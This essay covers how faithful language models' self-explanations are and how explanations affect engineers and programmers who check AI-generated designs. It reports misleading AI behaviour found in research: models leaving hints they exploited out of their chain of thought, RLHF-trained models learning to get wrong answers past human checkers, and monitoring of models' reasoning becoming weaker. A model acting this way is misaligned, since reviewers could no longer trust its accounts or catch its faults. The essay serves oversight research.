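A graph explains one experiment, whereas in meta-design a language model writes a program that generates a whole family of experiments. *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (Arlt, Duan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with polygons. To draw a polygon with N sides, a program draws a line, turns left by 360/N degrees and repeats this N times. Setting N to 7 gives a heptagon, and the same program draws other polygons when N changes.

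For quantum experiments, the model receives the first three states in a family, such as GHZ states of four, six and eight photons, and writes a short Python program that should produce a suitable experiment for any size. Running such a program to see which states it produces is easier than writing one, so the team generated 56 million random programs, computed their states and trained the model to predict the program from the states.

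They tried the model on 20 families and ran its programs for the first five members of each. For six families, the best program was right for all five. Construction rules were already known for four of these families, and the rules for the other two were new. For another six families, the best program was right for the three states the model had been given but then went wrong. For the remaining eight, it failed within the first three.

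The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* (2026) presents readability as a main benefit of the method. In it, Krenn says that explaining earlier AI designs often took days or weeks, "if we understood them at all". The programs are plausibly easier to understand, because a loop shows which group of parts repeats as the experiment grows, while someone who had only a diagram of the eight-photon version would have to find that pattern themselves. But Arlt and colleagues did not test whether physicists understand the programs faster or more accurately than diagrams.

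Their own results include a short, readable program that could mislead. For a family called the Dyck 1 states, the program produces the right states for the three given sizes but omits terms for larger ones. It also places crystals that contribute nothing to the result. A reader would have to calculate the states to discover either fault.

The polygon example shows why being able to follow a program is not enough. The correct turns for three, four and five sides are 120, 90 and 72 degrees. The rule

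120 − 30(N − 3) + 6(N − 3)(N − 4)

gives the same three values, so a program that used it would draw a perfect triangle, square and pentagon. For a hexagon, it would turn by 66 degrees, and the shape would not close. Both programs are equally easy to read. A reader can reject the faulty one without drawing anything if they know that the turns must add up to 360 degrees, since 6 × 66 is 396. That knowledge comes from geometry and appears nowhere in either program.

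A program probably makes the pattern of a design easier to see than a single diagram does, but the reader still has to work out why the pattern works. A physicist who knew why could prove that a construction is right for every size, while Arlt and colleagues checked only five sizes. The model does not check its own programs, as Gragera Garcés (2026) notes in *Meta-design*, so someone has to compute the fidelity separately. By April 2026, nobody had built the experiments.

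### Choosing tests from an explanation

Thompson and Layzell's explanation is missing a central piece, but it still predicts a fault that the original tests could not reveal. The circuit measures how long its input stays high, not how often the input repeats. Suppose a signal repeats 1,000 times a second but is high for only 50 microseconds each time. It has the same frequency as the slow tone, but the output should go to 5 volts, as it does for the fast tone. The experiment used about 2.5 million test tones, all high for half of each cycle. Anyone who wanted to use the circuit on real signals would now know to test it with signals that are high for more or less than half of each cycle.

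Their analysis also helps to predict whether the circuit will keep working, which is hard to establish by testing. A circuit with feedback can run normally for a long time and then change its behaviour without any outside cause, and half-second tests would almost never catch this. Thompson and Layzell judged such a change very unlikely here, because the logic returns to the same state every time the input goes high, which happens 1,000 times a second with the slow tone. This reasoning does not apply to gradual changes in the chip, such as ageing, which could alter the unknown effect that stores the pulse length. The circuit would need separate tests for those changes.

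Knowing how one of the gravitational-wave detector layouts works helps a physicist decide where to recompute its performance. When the team scored sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the program found layouts with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. A physicist who knows that a layout relies on a narrow resonance will check the frequencies in between. One who knows that the supernova design relies on 10-gram mirrors will look at thermal noise and at errors in the mirrors' mass. The team also changed parameters by 1% and by 0.1%, then retuned whatever an operator could adjust, such as laser power. Retuning made up for most of the changes, and from the rest the team could tell which parts a manufacturer would have to make most precisely.

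An explanation can also be wrong and misdirect the tests, so treating it as a hypothesis and checking its predictions is safer. *Programming Quantum Circuit Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach when it has a language model interpret a quantum circuit. The model receives an unlabelled list of the circuit's operations and has no tools or simulations. It must say what the circuit computes and what it is probably for, cite particular operations as evidence, and predict the measurement results. It must also give alternative interpretations, list what can't be determined from the circuit, and state its confidence. The model may decline to give numerical predictions if it can't work them out reliably. If it does give them and the circuit is small, a simulator can compute the true probabilities to check whether the interpretation fits.

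## Whether a model's explanation reflects how it chose the design

Suppose a language model chooses a steel bracket over an aluminium one for an outdoor antenna and explains that steel is stiffer. Anyone can confirm this by looking up the stiffness of both metals. But the model may have picked steel because the request included the purchasing manager's preference for it. A reviewer who believes the explanation will expect the model to pick steel again for similar brackets, whatever the manager prefers, and will see less reason to ask whether aluminium would have been better.

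A faithful explanation would mention the manager. Nobody can read a model's reasons directly, so researchers test faithfulness by changing the request, changing the model's written reasoning, using the explanation to predict the model's other choices, or looking at the network's internal activity. Most of their experiments use short questions about subjects such as medicine, film reviews and everyday situations, so the results apply to engineering only by analogy. The replays of the stent agent by Starostina and colleagues are an exception.

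### Adding a factor and looking for it in the explanation

A tester can check the model's explanation of the bracket by sending the request twice, once with the line about the purchasing manager and once without it. If the model picks steel with the line and aluminium without it, the line changed the choice, and a faithful explanation of the steel bracket has to mention the line.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they put worked examples before a multiple-choice question and ordered the options in each example so that the right answer was always (A). The models then often picked (A) on the new question even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

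Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models trained to write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was (A). When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. They also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. It learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. A design agent that had learned to exploit an error in its simulator might also leave the exploit out of its explanation, though Chen and colleagues did not test design tasks.

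These figures describe models from early 2025, and the test has since become harder to run. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models seldom follow such hints. If a hint changes only two answers in a thousand, the tester has just two explanations to examine, and they reveal little about the other 998.

The test also has a loophole, because it looks only at cases where the hint mattered. A model that mentioned every line of every request would score 100%, and its explanations would be useless to a reviewer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure that closes the loophole by also counting the cases where the added words made no difference. Suppose a tester adds the line about the manager to 100 different bracket requests and gets these results:

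| | Explanation mentions the manager | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| The line changed the choice | 40 | 10 |
| The line did not change the choice | 10 | 40 |

The measure is the correlation between influence and mention. If the cells are a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

which here gives (1,600 − 100) / 2,500 = 0.6. A perfect set of explanations scores 1. Cheah and colleagues count a model that always mentions the manager, or never does, as scoring 0.

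Both versions of the test treat influence as either present or absent, which suits multiple-choice questions better than designs. For example, the table of strains affected the size of the stent agent's first change but not the kind of change it made. An explanation that mentioned only the table would still get full marks under yes-or-no scoring.

### Editing the chain of thought

Another test changes the model's reasoning but not the request. For example, the steel beam that spans 6 m and may sag by 24 mm needs a second moment of area of about 7,030 cm⁴. The tester edits the model's partial chain of thought, changing the span to 5 m and the permitted sag to 20 mm, then lets the model continue. With these values, the beam needs only about 4,070 cm⁴. If the model now proposes a section close to 4,070 cm⁴, its answer depends on the written calculation. If it still proposes about 7,030 cm⁴ without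 comment, the answer came from another source, perhaps the figures in the request or a decision the model had already reached. The model may also correct the span, which is good engineering but reveals little about faithfulness.

A cruder version of the test cuts the model's chain of reasoning short and makes it answer immediately. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried both versions and several others on multiple-choice questions. How much the answers depended on the chain varied greatly from task to task, and on most tasks the larger models' answers depended on it less.

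A chain of thought can determine the answer and still be incomplete. In the bracket example, the manager's preference might lead the model to calculate stiffness, which favours steel, and skip weight, which favours aluminium. Editing the stiffness calculation would change the choice, so the chain would pass this test even though it never mentions the manager's preference.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, often matters. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. A result that appears in a late layer can return to an earlier one only if the model writes it down and reads it back, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last has to pass through the chain of thought. Models learn from human writing, so they usually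 write these steps in language that people can follow.

By this reasoning, a chain of thought is probably more informative about some parts of a design than others. Sizing the members of a three-storey frame takes many dependent steps, and a model without tools would have to write most of them down. Choosing steel over aluminium takes very few steps, so a model can do it without writing any of them down.

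Korbak and colleagues describe several ways the text could become less useful. Training that rewards only correct results may let the language drift from plain English. Rewarding steps that look good may make the text a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. New kinds of network might reason internally and write none of it down.

The outlook for readable reasoning is not encouraging. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to weaken and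 that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

### Predicting the model's other choices

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help a reader predict the model's choices in similar cases. Suppose the model has picked steel for the antenna bracket "because the arm is long and must not bend". A reader sees the same request with a shorter arm and a site near the sea, and guesses which metal the model will pick. The tester compares the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation.

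Mayne and colleagues turn this comparison into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a reader predicts 70 of 100 choices correctly without the explanations and 80 with them, the gain is 10/30, or 33% of the gap to perfect prediction. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled the reader on balance.

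Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions came from seven public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff leaving a company, and whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Each of the 7,000 altered cases differed from its original in at most two features. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as the readers. Every model's explanations helped the readers, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%.

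The average gain varied widely by subject, from 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes to only 6.0% for the accident dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which would now kill the men.

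An explanation like this is worse than none, because a reader who takes the principle seriously will predict the wrong choice. Depending on the model, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases. Very small models had the highest rates, but the rates for leading models were still about 6% to 9%. In the breast cancer questions, explanations misled all five readers 1.83 times as often when the altered case changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Changing the degree of malignancy, which had the most influence on the models' answers, did not make misleading explanations more common. So a reviewer can't assume that explanations are least reliable, or most reliable, on the factors that matter most.

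A sensible explanation might help a reader even if it contained no knowledge of how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family:

| Model explained | Gain from its own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
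| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation helped more than another model's, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions, and the consistency of the result supports that interpretation. But another model's explanation provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of the help seems to come from good reasoning about the question, which any capable model can supply, rather than from the model's knowledge of itself.

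*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses both people and language models as readers. Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too, although it covers only one type of question.

In a variation of the test, the model predicts its own behaviour. An engineer could ask it for the smallest change to the bracket request that would make it pick aluminium instead. If the answer is to halve the arm's length, the engineer can submit the changed request in a new conversation and check whether the model does pick aluminium. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tried this with ten open models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences that might contradict each other. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The models belong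 to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are well behind today's best.

Kalyvas and colleagues also found that a prompt can make explanations look better while making them less faithful. When they told a model to identify the main reasons for its answer before it edited the text, its edits became smaller and fell more often on the words that people had marked as important. But the edits changed the model's answer less often. The prompt apparently pushed the model towards reasons that people would give. A design template that requires reasons under headings such as "strength" and "cost" might have a similar effect, because a model can give a reason under every heading, whether or not that reason affected its choice.

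### Comparing the explanation with internal activity

The network represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, that change from layer to layer. Researchers can sometimes trace these numbers to see how a model reached an answer, then compare that with the model's own description. Anthropic did this for simple addition in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

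The description gave a correct way to add, but the network had not added that way. Similarly, a model could give a correct textbook calculation for a beam without having used it to choose the design.

Tracing features takes expert work, so researchers have looked for ways to translate activations directly into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model. One receives the activations and writes a description of them, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Instead, a description counts as good if the second copy can reconstruct the activations from it.

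The score is the share of variation recovered:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

The pair first learns to write and read summaries of text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still leave out 20% to 40% of the variation.

A high score does not prove that the network uses what the description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 had read a line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, converted the new text back into activations and used the difference to adjust the network. The model's next line then often ended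 in "mouse" or "house". The adjustment worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, but it showed that the plan in the description had affected the output.

The same procedure could test an explanation of a design. Suppose a model picks a thickness of 28 mm for the small beam with two loads and explains that the beam must be stiff in service, but the description of its activations as it writes "28 mm" mentions only that the checker allows 2 mm of sag. An engineer could change the 2 to a 3 in the description and adjust the network to match. If the model chose the thickness to meet the checker's limit, the thickness should fall to about 24 mm, enough to keep the sag within 3 mm. If it stays at 28 mm, the limit may not have affected the choice, or the adjustment may have failed, as it did about half the time with the rhyme.

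These descriptions have helped to find faults. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the network had become fixated on the user's first language being Russian, which led the researchers to training data where someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions also showed the model treating some situations as tests without writing that it did so. The researchers could not confirm such a belief directly, so they checked that signs of it were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and rarer when the tests were more realistic.

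The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king who does not appear in the text. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. So an engineer has reason to follow up a mention of corrosion, but a specific rate, such as 0.1 mm a year, may be made up.

Other methods of interpreting a network can also produce plausible but meaningless explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" that matched the emotions in the photographs, because it ran so many comparisons that some matched by chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several popular methods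 can give plausible explanations even of an untrained network with random weights. Running a new tool on such a network is therefore a useful control. If the tool explains the untrained network's "choice" of steel just as convincingly as the trained network's, its explanation is no evidence of how the trained network chose.

In the December 2026 update, Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks completely and now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey argues that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates incidents in which models misbehaved, since these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe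 early results with an improved method for reading the concepts in a network's middle layers. All of these tools need access to the network's activations, which a firm that uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't usually have.

### The dispute over the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that the existing tests do not suit self-explanations. Most alter the input and check whether the output changes, but a language model's output can change for reasons unrelated to the alteration. The model may answer the same request differently on different runs, or change its answer because of a missing comma. It may also ignore the input and rely on memory. Some models still classify a review as positive or negative after testers remove every word that expresses a feeling.

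They also object that many tests assume each part of the input contributes separately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes such methods, which score each word's importance by deleting or replacing it alone, and notes that these scores miss words that matter only together. This is a serious problem in engineering, where quantities usually interact. For the steel beam, the required second moment of area is proportional to the load times the cube of the span. An extra 5 kN per metre raises it by about 1,760 cm⁴ on a 6 m span but only by about 220 cm⁴ on a 3 m span, so no single importance score for the load could be right for both.

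The prediction test by Mayne and colleagues avoids some of these problems. It compares how accurately a reader predicts the model's answers on the same altered cases with and without the explanation. Random changes in those answers make both predictions harder, so they are more likely to hide a benefit than to create one. Because of this randomness, even a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have had an estimated gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of what the explanations failed to predict. The altered cases also came from real records and often changed two features at once, so the test did not depend on artificial edits or on separating the contributions of individual features.

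Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, arguing that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. But a model with no access would explain its own answers no better than other models could. The Gemma 3 models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 points, even though these models wrote no chain of thought they could have consulted. This counts against the strongest form of the claim, but the advantage is small, so it is still reasonable to doubt any particular explanation.

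Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, which suits design review. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This seems too strong for claims that an engineer can check, such as a calculation of a beam's sag, but the warning applies to statements such as "I considered fatigue and found that it was not a concern". Without the calculation, the engineer has only the model's report of what it did, and persuasive wording can make a false report harder to notice.

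### Training models to name what mattered

Cheah and colleagues tried to make explanations more faithful by rewarding faithful ones. They began with questions such as "Why did Jordan stay late at the office to finish a colleague's report?" A model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. With "secretly" added before "stay late", the model might answer instead that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should then mention "secretly", because that word changed the answer.

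The researchers recorded a model's answers with and without such additions, and kept equal numbers of cases in which the addition did and did not change the answer. During training, the model received the changed question and its own answer, then wrote 16 explanations. An explanation earned one point if it mentioned an addition that had changed the answer or left out one that had not, and zero otherwise. Training then made the model more likely to write explanations like those that earned a point.

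The experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Before training, the correlation between influence and mention was close to zero. After training, it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen when the inserted words were neutral and chosen at random. If the explanations were as likely to mention a word that had no influence as to omit one that did, Llama's would have been right about whether the inserted word had an influence 77% of the time and Qwen's 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

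For hints such as a teacher's opinion about the answer, the reported correlations are higher (0.664 and 0.607). These figures need confirmation, because the paper gives the same pair for a different experiment. In that experiment, the models learned only to say yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their answer. They became fairly good at this, but when explaining an answer, they often wrote that the word had not affected it. Recognising an influence and mentioning it therefore seem to be separate skills, and a model may need training in both.

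The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all to new kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama had a correlation of only 0.18 on the hints, and Qwen showed no similar effect. A model trained to report the influence of a purchasing manager's preference might therefore fail to report the influence of an old drawing attached to the request.

Cheah and colleagues also point out that training can change a model's answers, but they recorded which additions mattered before training and did not update the record. An explanation might therefore earn a point for mentioning a word that no longer affected the answer. They did not measure how often this happened, or whether the models became worse at answering the questions. A design team using the method would have to repeat the recordings as the model changed, and each recording might require the agent to produce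 the whole design again.

Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. A short explanation contains fewer false statements about what mattered, but it may leave out the assumptions and rejected alternatives that a design reviewer needs.

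## How explanations affect the people who check

An explanation can help a reviewer find a fault in a design, or it can persuade the reviewer to approve a faulty one. Researchers study this by giving people problems and an AI's answers, some of them wrong, and varying the explanation. They call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance. The older experiments mostly used problems that anyone can attempt, but in some newer ones programmers check code, which is closer to engineering.

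### Explanations for right and wrong answers

In many early studies, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But the AI was usually more accurate than the people, so they could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. To rule this out, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right.

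Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was an argument of a sentence or two. The researchers wrote these arguments or adapted them from a textbook, for wrong answers as well as right ones. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

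On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the words behind the answer were also highlighted. In none of the tasks did any explanation significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled. On the book reviews, however, highlighting the words behind the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could spot those mistakes unaided.

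### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports only that a maze has a route to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws the route, the person only has to check whether the line crosses a wall. Highlighting words in a review shows what influenced the AI, but the reader must still read the whole review to check the AI's answer.

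Easy verification can make even a poor adviser useful. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI's answer is right and, if it isn't, solves the problem alone. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, independently, together they are right with probability

a + (1 − a)·h.

An AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%, and one that is right half the time would raise it to 90%.

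Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 showed such a gain, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence alone were enough to produce it. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

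Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea and registered most of their predictions in advance. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and that route crossed a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

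The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance on mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, although the researchers had predicted a reduction on the 25 × 25 mazes. It did reduce over-reliance on 50 × 50 mazes, by 1.74 on the study's statistical scale (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76). If that scale is log-odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about 5.7 times as high without the route.

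Written directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same route as a highlighted path but take effort to trace, and they helped no more than giving no explanation. So a route that people could check in principle does not always help them. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results by proposing that people check when they expect avoiding errors to be worth the effort. Consistent with this, raising the payment for solving a maze correctly from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. However, the experiment gave explanations an unusually good chance of helping, because every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong route. A language model can support a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious flaw.

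### Wrong answers that pass a quick check

A check can take little effort and still miss most faults. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model can make this problem worse. The study used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for output that people, or a program imitating them, would approve.

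People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of several thousand words. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on tests of their own. Training made them accept more wrong answers:

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
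|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted approval by judges of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preference of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed.

The programming reward was based on how the students checked programs. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The model learned to write wrong programs that also passed the students' own tests, which it had never seen. Its code also became harder to read, so the students relied more on testing and less on following the logic. They spent slightly longer on each program than before but made more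 mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

Both models were small and are now old, so we can infer little about current models from these rates. But the result qualifies Fok and Weld's argument, because making a check easier helps only if wrong answers usually fail it. For example, if reviewers always recompute the stress in a bracket's arm but seldom look at its bolts, a model trained to win their approval could learn to design brackets with sound arms and weak bolts.

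### Newer studies, including programmers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions may become less useful for spotting wrong answers, since the trained models in the study by Wen and colleagues gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers than the untrained ones did.

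Sun describes a fact-checking experiment in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% opened both every time. Some used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Easy access to evidence may be why the result differs from that of Bansal and colleagues, although the tasks differed in other ways too.

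*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged whether assertions written by language models for working programs were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, much as a specification does for a device. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what guessing would achieve. They were equally confident in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

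At these rates, a programmer's approval is weak evidence that an assertion is correct. If 80% of all assertions are correct, an approved one has only about an 85% chance of being correct.

Some assertions came with a comment in plain English. Comments did not improve accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a programmer who reads a restated assertion still has to compare it with the program. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions seemed to do harm. Programmers who saw them were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, and they were significantly more confident. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only when compared with exact comments.

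A worked example might have helped more. One assertion described a program that returns the entries two lists have in common. The assertion was wrong when an entry appeared twice, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the program correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. Anyone can confirm the error from this one case. Kaufman and colleagues did not test explanations of this kind.

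In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people nine proposed code changes, each with an AI's advice to accept or reject it. Participants rated their trust in the AI at 3.41 out of 5 when they saw only its advice, and 3.99 when they also saw its review comments and detailed notes on particular lines. They agreed with the AI most often, 89% of the time, when they saw the comments without the detailed notes. Gao and colleagues suggest that extra detail may prompt people to question the advice. But neither trust nor agreement measures how often people caught wrong advice.

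People with a professional duty to check may behave differently from paid volunteers. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes trials at Meta in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the fixes took longer, apparently because they felt responsible for vetting them. The team then collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, with the option to open them. This eliminated the delay but also removed a prompt to check the fixes.

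### Two explanations of one bracket

The cost-benefit account amounts to a simple inequality. A reviewer checks a design if

c < p·d·L,

where c is the cost of checking, p is the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a fault, d is the chance that the check would find it, and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose an AI designs a steel bracket that holds an antenna 0.5 m from a wall. The antenna and any ice on it weigh 400 N. The arm is a flat bar 40 mm high and 10 mm thick. Two bolts, one 40 mm above the other, fix the bracket to the wall, and each can safely take a pull of 3,000 N.

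A fluent rationale might say that the deep steel arm resists bending and that two bolts give a secure connection with a comfortable margin. A load path instead follows the force from the antenna to the wall:

- The load bends the arm at the wall with a moment of 400 × 0.5 = 200 N·m.
- The stress in the arm is 75 MPa, well below the 235 MPa at which the steel starts to deform permanently.
- With the lower bolt as the pivot, the pull on the upper bolt is 200 / 0.04 = 2,000 N, which is within its limit.

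The bolt calculation is wrong. Dividing 200 by 0.04 gives 5,000, so the upper bolt is badly overloaded. A reviewer with a calculator would find this error quickly, but the fluent rationale for the same bolts contains no calculation to check.

Suppose a reviewer given only a fluent rationale needs 45 minutes to work out the forces from the drawing, at a cost of $75, while a reviewer given the load path can recompute it in six minutes for $10. Either check would find a fault. If the reviewer puts the chance of a fault at 3%, and a fault would cost $2,000, the expected loss from not checking is $60, so the reviewer will do the $10 check but not the $75 one. If confident wording also lowers the reviewer's estimate to 1%, the expected loss falls to $20, and the longer check looks even less worthwhile.

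If the bracket could fall on someone, L is far higher and both checks are worth doing. But the inequality describes what reviewers do, so L measures how much the loss matters to them. A reviewer with a deadline may still skip the longer check if someone else would bear most of the harm.

A load path can also leave out a load. Suppose the AI corrects the design by moving the bolts 100 mm apart. The pull on the upper bolt really is 2,000 N now, and every line of the load path is right. The bracket can still fail, because a sideways wind force of 400 N would bend the bar in its thin direction and produce four times the stress, or 300 MPa. The load path doesn't mention wind, so recomputing it cannot find this fault, and d is zero however little effort the check takes. A neat calculation with a missing load could mislead a reviewer much as the incomplete comments seem to have misled programmers.

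The load path also can't show that steel is a better choice than aluminium. The reviewer would need the same figures for both metals to compare them. Fok and Weld make the same point about a maze with three exits, where one route can't show which exit is nearest.

### What carries over to engineering review

None of these experiments had engineers look for faults in a physical device. The cost-benefit account probably applies to engineering reviews too, at least for calculations, because they have definite answers and reviewers know the methods. Overconfidence in wrong work may also occur, since it appeared among professional programmers. The effects would probably differ in size, because participants spent minutes on each problem for small payments, whereas an engineer may spend days on a review and be legally responsible for the result.

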